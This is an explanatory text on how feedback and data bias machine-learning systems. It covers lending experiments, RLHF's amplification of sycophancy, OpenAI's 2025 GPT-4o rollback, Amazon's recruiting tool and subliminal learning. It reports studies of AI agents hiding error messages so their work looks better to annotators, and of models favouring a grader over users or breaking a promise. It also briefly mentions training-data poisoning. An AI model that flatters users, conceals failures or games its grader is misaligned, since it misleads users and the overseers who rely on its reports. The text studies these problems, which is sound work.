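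To correct for having accepted only one in ten, the bank must also give each exploratory borrower a weight of 10, which is 1 divided by the chance of acceptance. The 40 defaults then count as 400 correct refusals, and the estimated accuracy is (7,200 + 400) / 10,000 = 76%, which is the true figure. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that with this weighting a lender can in principle find the best policy, as long as every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. But if the bank accepted only one in a thousand, each of its two or so exploratory borrowers would count as a thousand people, and the estimate would depend mostly on luck.

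The financial cost can be modest. Suppose a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700, so lending is profitable if more than 70% of borrowers repay. With 160 repaid and 40 in default, the 200 exploratory loans would earn 160 × $300 − 40 × $700 = $20,000, and lending to 2,000 such people the next year would earn $200,000. If only half had repaid, the model would have been right to refuse them, and the experiment would have lost $40,000.

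*JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, gives a rough idea of how much exploration lowers performance in a more detailed setting. Making 8% of decisions exploratory over nine months lowered the average score, measured in dollars per decision, by about 0.5%. The study didn't evaluate the full effect on the money collected.

Exploration may harm people in ways that don't appear in the bank's accounts. The 40 borrowers who default end up with debts and damaged credit records, partly so that the bank can improve its model. Two people with identical applications also get different answers by chance. But refusing the 1,600 creditworthy people harms them too, and without exploration nobody would find out about them. For small loans, exploration seems fairly easy to defend, especially if the bank limits the amounts and is lenient with exploratory borrowers who fall behind.

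Randomizing decisions is much harder to justify when a court is deciding whom to release. Kilbertus and colleagues call full randomization unethical there, since it would mean "releasing defendants by a coin flip". Giving defendants whom a judge considers dangerous even a small chance of release puts strangers at risk for the sake of better data. With insurance fraud, more honest customers face an investigation. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* recommends picking claims with probability proportional to their predicted risk, so that suspicious claims still get most of the attention. Sending a few patrols to randomly chosen streets would probably do less harm than any of these, although it might prevent less crime.

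A lender can also limit exploration to applicants below the cutoff. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest that it could accept everyone its model expects to repay and accept some of the rest at random, so nobody would lose a loan because of the experiment.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Where experiments are unacceptable, lenders often use reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes. A model trained on accepted applicants predicts what would have happened to the refused ones, and the lender treats the predictions as data. This works if refused people would repay as often as accepted people with the same recorded characteristics. But a loan officer may have refused someone because of something that never went into the file, such as an evasive answer in an interview. And if no accepted applicants resemble the refused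 ones, the predictions rest only on the model's assumptions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that standard corrections for skewed samples often fail for selective labels, even when the file contains everything the officer knew, because a person whose chance of acceptance was zero would need an infinite weight.

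Differences between decision-makers can help estimate what would have happened to people who were refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that someone refused by one official might have been accepted by another. Suppose a bank assigns applications at random to a strict officer, who approves 60%, and a lenient one, who approves 90%. If 15% of the lenient officer's borrowers default, they are 13.5% of that officer's applicants. Only the outcomes of the refused 10% are unknown, so the default rate among all applicants must be between 13.5% and 23.5%. The strict officer's records alone would leave a range of 40 points. The method needs random or nearly random assignment, because if the lenient officer always got the safest applicants, that officer's records would understate the risk among all applicants.

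De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' agreement instead. If experienced officials would consistently make the same decision about a certain kind of case, the developer can treat that decision as the missing outcome. This is reasonable when the officials know something that the data don't contain, but dangerous when they share a prejudice, because the model would then learn the prejudice as fact.

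The most cautious approach is to work with the whole range of possible outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues train a model under a nearly worst-case assumption about whether refused applicants would have repaid, within limits the lender considers plausible. In a simulated lending market, the results closely matched those of a model trained on every applicant's outcome. But a lender with no idea of the limits has to allow for any repayment rate from 0% to 100% among the applicants it refused.

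D'Amour, drawing on a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, describes a randomized trial in which some loan officers get advice from an AI system and others don't. The lender can then measure exactly how much the advice changes the quality of the officers' decisions, even though nobody sees what refused applicants would have done. For an AI system that would decide alone, the trial can give only a range for how well the system would do. If it would approve 5% of applicants whom the officers refused, for example, the outcomes for that 5% remain unknown.

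## What do language models learn from human approval?

A chatbot can learn from how people react to its answers. If someone gives an answer a thumbs-up, that click may become training data, and the next version will write more answers like it. Companies also pay annotators to say which of two answers is better. Either way, developers use approval as a proxy for quality. People often like answers that agree with them, so one likely result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes even when it is false or unwise.

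### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe three stages:

1. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. Annotators compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score, called the reward.
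3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Annotators follow written instructions, as in other labeling tasks, but they only choose between answers and never give a score. The scores come from the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, since adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

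In the third stage, developers penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, because answers that chase an imperfect score can get worse. In the ideal case, the result is

probability of an answer after training = probability before × e^(βr) / Z

where r is the answer's reward and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimization strength, β, measures how hard training pushes toward high scores compared with the penalty for change.

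### When agreement earns more reward

Suppose a user wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds. Before RLHF, the chatbot agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Annotators then compare pairs of answers, one that agrees and one that corrects, and choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The reward model fits this preference by giving the agreeing answer a reward about 0.5 higher, because 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62.

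For simplicity, suppose all agreeing answers have the same reward, and so do all correcting ones. At an optimization strength of 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or 2.7. The odds rise from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 1.16, so the chatbot now agrees 54% of the time.

| Optimization strength | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
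| 2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 8 | 55 | 96% |

At high strengths, the chatbot agrees far more often than annotators preferred agreement, exaggerating a mild preference much as the image model exaggerated the share of women among cooks. The result also depends on how often the chatbot agreed before RLHF. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, a strength of 2 would raise that to just 2.7%, so a model that already strongly favors the correct answer has some protection.

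*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones, where r is an answer's reward and β is the strength of training. When training is weak, the result depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. When it is stronger, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the result.

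For example, suppose every correcting answer gets a reward of 0. Most agreeing answers get −0.2, but one in twenty is charming enough to get 2. Agreeing answers average −0.09, so gentle training makes agreement slightly rarer. But at a training strength of 2, the charming answers become so common that agreement rises from 30% to 59% of all answers.

Counting the annotators' choices can also be misleading. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of nine ordinary corrections, but only 1% with a tenth, excellent one. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its reward is slightly below the corrections' average because the formula gives a lopsided loss more weight than a narrow win.

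Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favor agreement. An answer that agrees with the user can feel kinder, even to an annotator who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the annotator may hold the same false belief and think the answer is right. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that this second problem is worst when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, as happens with a thumbs-up button.

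### Measuring the gap and closing it

To find out how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's error, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, either a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

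On most prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher than agreement. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer sycophantic more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the rest. This is good evidence that the reward gap predicts the direction of the change. However, the 128 answers came from a model instructed to agree or correct, and spontaneous answers may differ.

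The researchers also propose a penalty. During training, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest amount that prevents an increase in agreement is

penalty = (1/β) × ln(average e^(βr) of agreeing answers / average e^(βr) of correcting answers)

In the antibiotics example this is 0.5, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that this correction changes the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy.

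The penalty only prevents an increase, so the chatbot would still agree with three false claims in ten. The penalty also requires a program that can detect agreement and identify which beliefs are false. An answer can endorse a belief just by leaving out the facts against it, and training would reward any form of agreement that the program misses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter.

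OpenAI explains in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believes that this reward, together with several other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the episode doesn't prove that the clicks alone were to blame.

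OpenAI's usual tests of the new version looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against the good test results and released the new version.

The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward, because both measured whether users liked the answers. A model trained for approval will probably do well on a test of approval, just as the hospital's cost model would have passed any test of how well it predicted costs.

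By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is probably a better proxy than a click but still measures approval.

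### What users approve of

Later experiments tested whether people prefer a sycophantic assistant. For one experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used different system prompts to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The ordinary version had no special instructions, while the others were told to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to factual questions, the accurate version got 81.9% right, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

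The researchers then recruited 200 people to discuss topics such as the four-day workweek with one of the versions, and 198 others to get feedback from one on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, although it was instructed to stay respectful. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small difference. Still, the results suggest that the ordinary model was already agreeable enough for most people, and that training on these ratings would steer a model away from behaving like the accurate version.

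Approval can also accompany harm. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on AI flattery, summarizes a study of 2,405 participants that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologize or make up. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet these participants trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

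### What else gets into the reward

An annotator's choice may depend on that day's work as well as on the two answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under strain, for instance after long exposure to accounts of abuse, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from annotators under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If annotators would otherwise be evenly split, the overall preference for comforting answers rises from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. At an optimization strength of 2, comforting answers would then rise from 50% to 56% of the total.

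Hiring more annotators for the same work wouldn't remove this shift, because the errors all point the same way. But the shift is so far only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data on annotators, and most of the evidence of strain they cite concerns content moderators, not people who compare chatbot answers. They propose checking whether annotators' choices drift during a work session, which would require records that companies rarely release.

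There is much better evidence that reward models inherit values from the language models developers build them on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same human preferences, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

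The same pattern appeared across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of such prompts. Models built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, the difference became small. But a pair that other researchers had trained on over 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, perhaps because their training method preserves more of the original model.

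One-word answers are a narrow test, and the comparisons may have contained little information about love or freedom. Where annotators' choices leave a question open, the base model acts as an inductive bias that settles it. A reward model trained on human preferences therefore reflects a mixture of the annotators' values and the base model's.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Sycophancy may come largely from earlier stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models whose developers had released a saved copy from each stage. The table shows how often the models displayed three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer when the user objected, echoing the user's opinion (50% would be neutral), and flattering or humoring people who asked for personal advice. "Examples" is the stage in which a model learns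 from sample answers.

| Test and model | Base model | After examples | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons correct answers: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons correct answers: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Echoes opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
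| Echoes opinions: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Echoes opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Humors people: SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Humors people: OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Humors people: Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The example answers had a much larger effect on personal advice. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, and that developers' choice of examples is more to blame than annotators' tastes.

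That conclusion is fair for these three models, but human approval could still have been an indirect cause. Larger chatbots that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. They also found that the preferred answers in the training data were, on average, more sycophantic than the rejected ones. All three models learned directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Larger models may behave differently.

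The table also fits Shapira and colleagues' theory better than it may seem to, because the theory doesn't predict that preference training always increases sycophancy. If agreement earns more reward on a third of prompts and less on the rest, the overall change could be small and in either direction.

### Approval from people who see only part of the work

An annotator who cares only about good results can still reward bad ones if part of the work is hidden. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to search the web sees its summary but not the pages it is based on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does in such cases.

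In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log, which is all the annotator sees. Suppose installation works half the time. A success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair, and not trying 0. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the annotator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The annotator therefore values such a log at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.

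| What the agent does | True average value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors because hiding them looks best to the annotator. Showing them would look better only if the annotator thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another of the researchers' examples, a successful installation produces no log output. If the annotator suspects that no output means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print a long log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

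They proved that these are the only two ways for RLHF to go wrong in this setting. For any way of behaving,

how good it looks = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose one behavior looks best to the annotator, but another, which looks worse, is really the best. By the formula, the annotator must either overestimate the first behavior more than the second or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call these outcomes deceptive inflation, in which the work looks better than it is, and overjustification, in which the agent gives up some real performance to make a good impression. Neither requires an intention to deceive. The theorem assumes unlimited feedback and a log that always looks the same after the same events.

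Developers may be unable to correct for this even if they know exactly what annotators can see and what they believe about the rest. Lang and colleagues proved that the annotators' true aim can still be undetermined. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. If an annotator considers the two cases equally likely, their feedback depends only on the average value they place on them. An average of 10 could mean that they value both cases at 10, or that they value success at 20 with errors suppressed and 0 without. Training on the second interpretation would teach the agent to suppress errors every time.

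More generally, two aims produce identical feedback if their average difference under the annotator's beliefs is the same for every possible log. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help distinguish them, just as data on more borrowers wouldn't have helped the bank work out which of its two identical columns mattered.

In some cases the feedback does determine the aim. The researchers tried four toy problems with a simulated annotator. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, while a version that took the annotator's limited view into account chose the right one in three, once by luck. Nobody knows a real annotator's beliefs exactly. The paper mentions a more practical idea, which is to combine many quick judgments with a few in which the annotator inspects everything.

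### Written principles and checkable answers

Some developers rely less on human approval. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that such rules resist sycophancy because they are mostly prohibitions. People asked which answer is better have to weigh accuracy, tone, length and much else at once, and they can easily mistake agreement with the user for quality. If they are asked what is wrong with an answer, they can often give a definite reply that someone can check. Each new prohibition also rules out more bad answers without letting any back in, so Cheng expects the remaining answers to be acceptable eventually.

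The first part of this argument is persuasive for factual errors. A rule against endorsing false claims addresses sycophancy directly, and whether a claim is false, such as the claim that antibiotics cure colds, doesn't depend on an annotator's wish to be kind. The last step is weaker, because an answer can follow every rule and still be useless. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may need positive feedback. Cheng also offers no new experiments. The model that applies the principles may itself lean toward agreement, as the models in Yang and colleagues' study did before any preference training.

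Developers can also reward answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem or code that passes its tests. A correct checker gives no extra reward for agreeing with the user. Yet in one test, OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 11.7 percentage points more often after a training stage of this kind, the largest increase from any stage. The reason is unclear. Rewards for solving math problems don't depend on how a model treats a user's political opinions, so the training may have let that behavior drift.

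Training with checkable rewards can also make a model too responsive to whatever does the grading. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain coding style, while the company's leadership or the users preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. If a model follows the grader, its two copies will write in different styles.

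The later a version came in the training run, the more its copies followed the grader over the company or the users. The documents affected more than coding style. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a tool that it then needed to finish its task. Whether the latest version kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents said the grader rewarded honesty or finished work. Checkable rewards remove the influence of annotators' preference for agreement but can teach a model to satisfy the grader instead. They also don't cover questions such as whether someone should apologize to a friend, where sycophancy can do a lot of damage.

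### How current models score

A model's sycophancy score depends on how the test applies pressure. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason. Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model, gave in 38.6% of the time, Mistral 7B 10.7% and Gemma 2 9B 0.8%. All three gave in more often when the user stated a wrong opinion over several rounds of conversation than when they stated it once.

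The ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time in one of Naveed and Fain's tests, which used opinions about language technology. Instructions to put accuracy first reduced this to 54.8%, so a developer can remove much of the sycophancy without retraining, if users accept the result.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. The new model also gave slightly more of what the company calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

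## How can bias get in without its operators noticing?

When OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the company's usual test results looked good because none of the tests measured sycophancy. Teams also miss biases they have already tried to remove and biases they did nothing obvious to cause.

### Deleting the gender column

A common precaution is to delete sensitive attributes, such as gender or race, before training. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. It often fails because other inputs reveal the deleted attribute.

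Suppose the hiring model whose raters underrated women learns from 1,000 equally able candidates, half of them women, and the raters gave every man a 7 and every woman a 6. The developer deletes the gender column, but 150 of the women and none of the men mention a women's club on their resumes. If the model minimizes squared error, its best prediction for each kind of resume, with or without a women's club, is again the average rating for that kind.

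| Resume | Candidates | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a women's club | 150 women | 6.0 |
| Doesn't mention one | 500 men and 350 women | 6.6 |

Deleting gender from the inputs reduced the average gap between men and women from 1 point to about 0.2. But the 150 women still score 0.6 points lower than equally able men, and a colleague who checks the list of inputs won't find gender on it.

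Deleting every mention of a women's club would close this gap, but real resumes contain many weaker clues that add up, even if none would look suspicious on its own. Suppose five verbs each appear twice as often on men's resumes as on women's, independently of one another. If half of the candidates are men, one of these verbs raises the chance that the writer is a man to 67%. All five together raise the odds to 2⁵, or 32 to 1, which is a 97% chance.

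The best-known case is an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported on it for Reuters from interviews with five people who knew the project. Starting in 2014, a team built programs that rated job candidates from one to five stars. It created 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from resumes that past candidates, mostly men, had sent the company over ten years.

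By 2015, Amazon realized that the system wasn't treating men and women equally for software and other technical jobs. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and resumes that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It gave little weight to skills that most applicants had, such as programming, and favored verbs that were more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured".

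The American Civil Liberties Union commentary *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* suggests that few of Amazon's existing engineers had attended those colleges. If so, the models could disadvantage women without identifying them, simply by favoring resumes that resembled the ones in their training data.

Dastin's report doesn't mention a gender column. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found, but the people Dastin interviewed said the programs might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017, both because of the bias and because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

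### Code that a language model writes

Amazon's engineers chose their own inputs, but many developers now ask a language model to write such programs, and the model may choose the inputs for them.

Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, tested which attributes language models choose when writing machine-learning code. They requested code for seven tasks, such as judging creditworthiness, predicting whether an offender would reoffend and predicting who would pass the bar exam. Each request listed the available attributes and said that the code could use any of them. The lists included sensitive attributes such as race, sex and age, useful ones such as savings, and three irrelevant ones: an ID number, a favorite color and a favorite prime number.

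Across nine language models, the code used a given sensitive attribute as an input in 88.3% of cases. (The abstract gives 87.7%, apparently because it includes a tenth model.) Rates for individual models ranged from 71.2% to 98.6%. The models were selective about which attributes they used. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used 89.1% of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0% of the irrelevant ones.

The researchers also asked for programs made of explicit rules, such as "if savings are above this amount, approve the loan", and these used sensitive attributes in only 58.7% of cases. A code reviewer would also notice a rule that refuses people because of their race much more easily than "race" in a list of 15 inputs.

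Telling the models to avoid biased code made little difference. Explicitly banning sensitive attributes and telling the models to think step by step worked best, but the machine-learning code still used those attributes more often than the explicit rules did. When the researchers showed the models finished programs and asked whether each one used a sensitive attribute, the models were about equally accurate for both kinds of code, so the gap wasn't due to the attributes being harder to recognize in machine-learning code.

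These figures measure only a risk of discrimination, because Bui and colleagues didn't run the code, and a model that has race as an input may or may not treat people differently because of it. Their list of sensitive attributes also includes age in a task about health insurance charges, although older people do need more care. Most of the language models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

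Leaving out sensitive attributes doesn't guarantee fairness either. Bui and colleagues note that a zip code can stand in for race. The hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs didn't use race, and in the invented example of recovery times, predictions improved for everyone when the hospital knew each patient's group. Whether to include an attribute therefore depends on the task, and someone should decide it deliberately, but a developer who asks for working code and gets it may not realize there was a decision to make.

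### A reward for goblins

A reward can also favor something that nobody meant to encourage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in unusual detail. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

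The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, but this time there was a clue to the cause. ChatGPT users could select a personality called "Nerdy", which was instructed to be playful and not take itself too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere.

The playful instructions could explain part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had made it worse. The company used Codex, its AI coding tool, to compare training answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward that stood out was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. It gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

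Such a preference can be too weak to notice in any one version. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and training multiplies the odds of that by 2.7, as in the antibiotics example. The next version mentions goblins in 2.7 answers per 1,000, which few users would notice. But if every new version started with the last one's habits and received the same reward, goblins would appear in about 13% of answers after five rounds.

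OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, the creature words also became more common in answers written without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI says the evidence suggests that the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

The habit could also spread through a feedback loop, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later training. OpenAI found many answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" among the example answers for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

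OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It used the words even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to curb them. This fits the explanation that the habit had spread beyond Nerdy, though OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused answers.

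OpenAI found the goblins because the word was rare and odd enough for users and employees to notice, a text search could count it, and its concentration in one personality showed where to look. Most biases don't produce such a distinctive word. Suppose a reward slightly favored encouraging men to ask for a raise, so that the chatbot encouraged 55% of men but only 50% of women in the same situation. Each answer would seem reasonable, and no user would see the advice that someone of the other gender got. A tester would have to think to compare the two, and would then need about 1,600 answers for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers would also have no single word to filter out of the training data afterwards.

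### A preference passed on through numbers

Even reading all of the training data may not reveal a bias. In 2025, researchers discovered that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) investigates when this happens.

Researchers from the University of Chicago instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these numbers without showing it the teacher's instructions. They then asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" In some experiments, it named the teacher's favorite far more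 often than it had before the fine-tuning.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers fine-tuned the student. They mostly used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of the addition. The effect was weak or absent when the rank was too low or too high, and the best rank differed from one animal to another. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't pass at any rank. When the researchers fine-tuned all of the student's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

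The preference also depended on the text around the question. The fine-tuning data for the student, a small open model called Qwen, included a standard line stating that it was Qwen. In one experiment with wolves, the student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 50.4% afterwards when the same line preceded the question. The figure was 12.9% without the line and 19.9% with a line stating that the student was ChatGPT. In similar experiments with cats and eagles, the researchers switched on the added weights only at the word "Qwen", and most of the effect remained. Fine-tuning had apparently tied the preference to that word.

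Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. Their evidence is good for small open models. But they acknowledge that the 2025 study found strong and consistent effects in larger OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's own service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies.

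These experiments also tested preferences for things like animals, trees and bands, not prejudices against people, so they aren't evidence that a social bias has ever entered a product this way. They do show that removing every suspicious word from model-written data isn't always enough, so a team should also know which model wrote the data and what instructions it had.

Someone could also bias training data on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that corrupting a tiny part of a web-sized collection is practical, and that the danger is greater when the data come from an outside company's model whose training is unknown. Unlike accidental bias, planted bias may be designed to pass inspection, so reading a sample of the data is a weaker safeguard than controlling where the data come from and who can change them.

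### Models trained on model-written text

Developers may train on model-written text without intending to, because so much of it is on the web. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links and 11.6% on the best-connected ones, such as Wikimedia's. The amount of such text in a training set therefore depends partly on which sites the developer favors.

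*Agentic Large Language Models* argues that training on such text makes social biases worse with every round, since models overproduce whatever was most common in their own training data. How far this goes depends on how much human text remains. Suppose human text has a gender gap of 10 points on some measure, and every model exaggerates the gap in its training text by 20%. If a share s of the next training set is model-written and the rest is new human text, then

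next gap = (1 − s) × 10 + s × 1.2 × current gap

| Model-written share | Gap after 1 round | After 5 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 12.0 | 24.9 | keeps growing |

With enough human text, the gap settles a little above its original level. It keeps growing only if the model-written share is more than five sixths.

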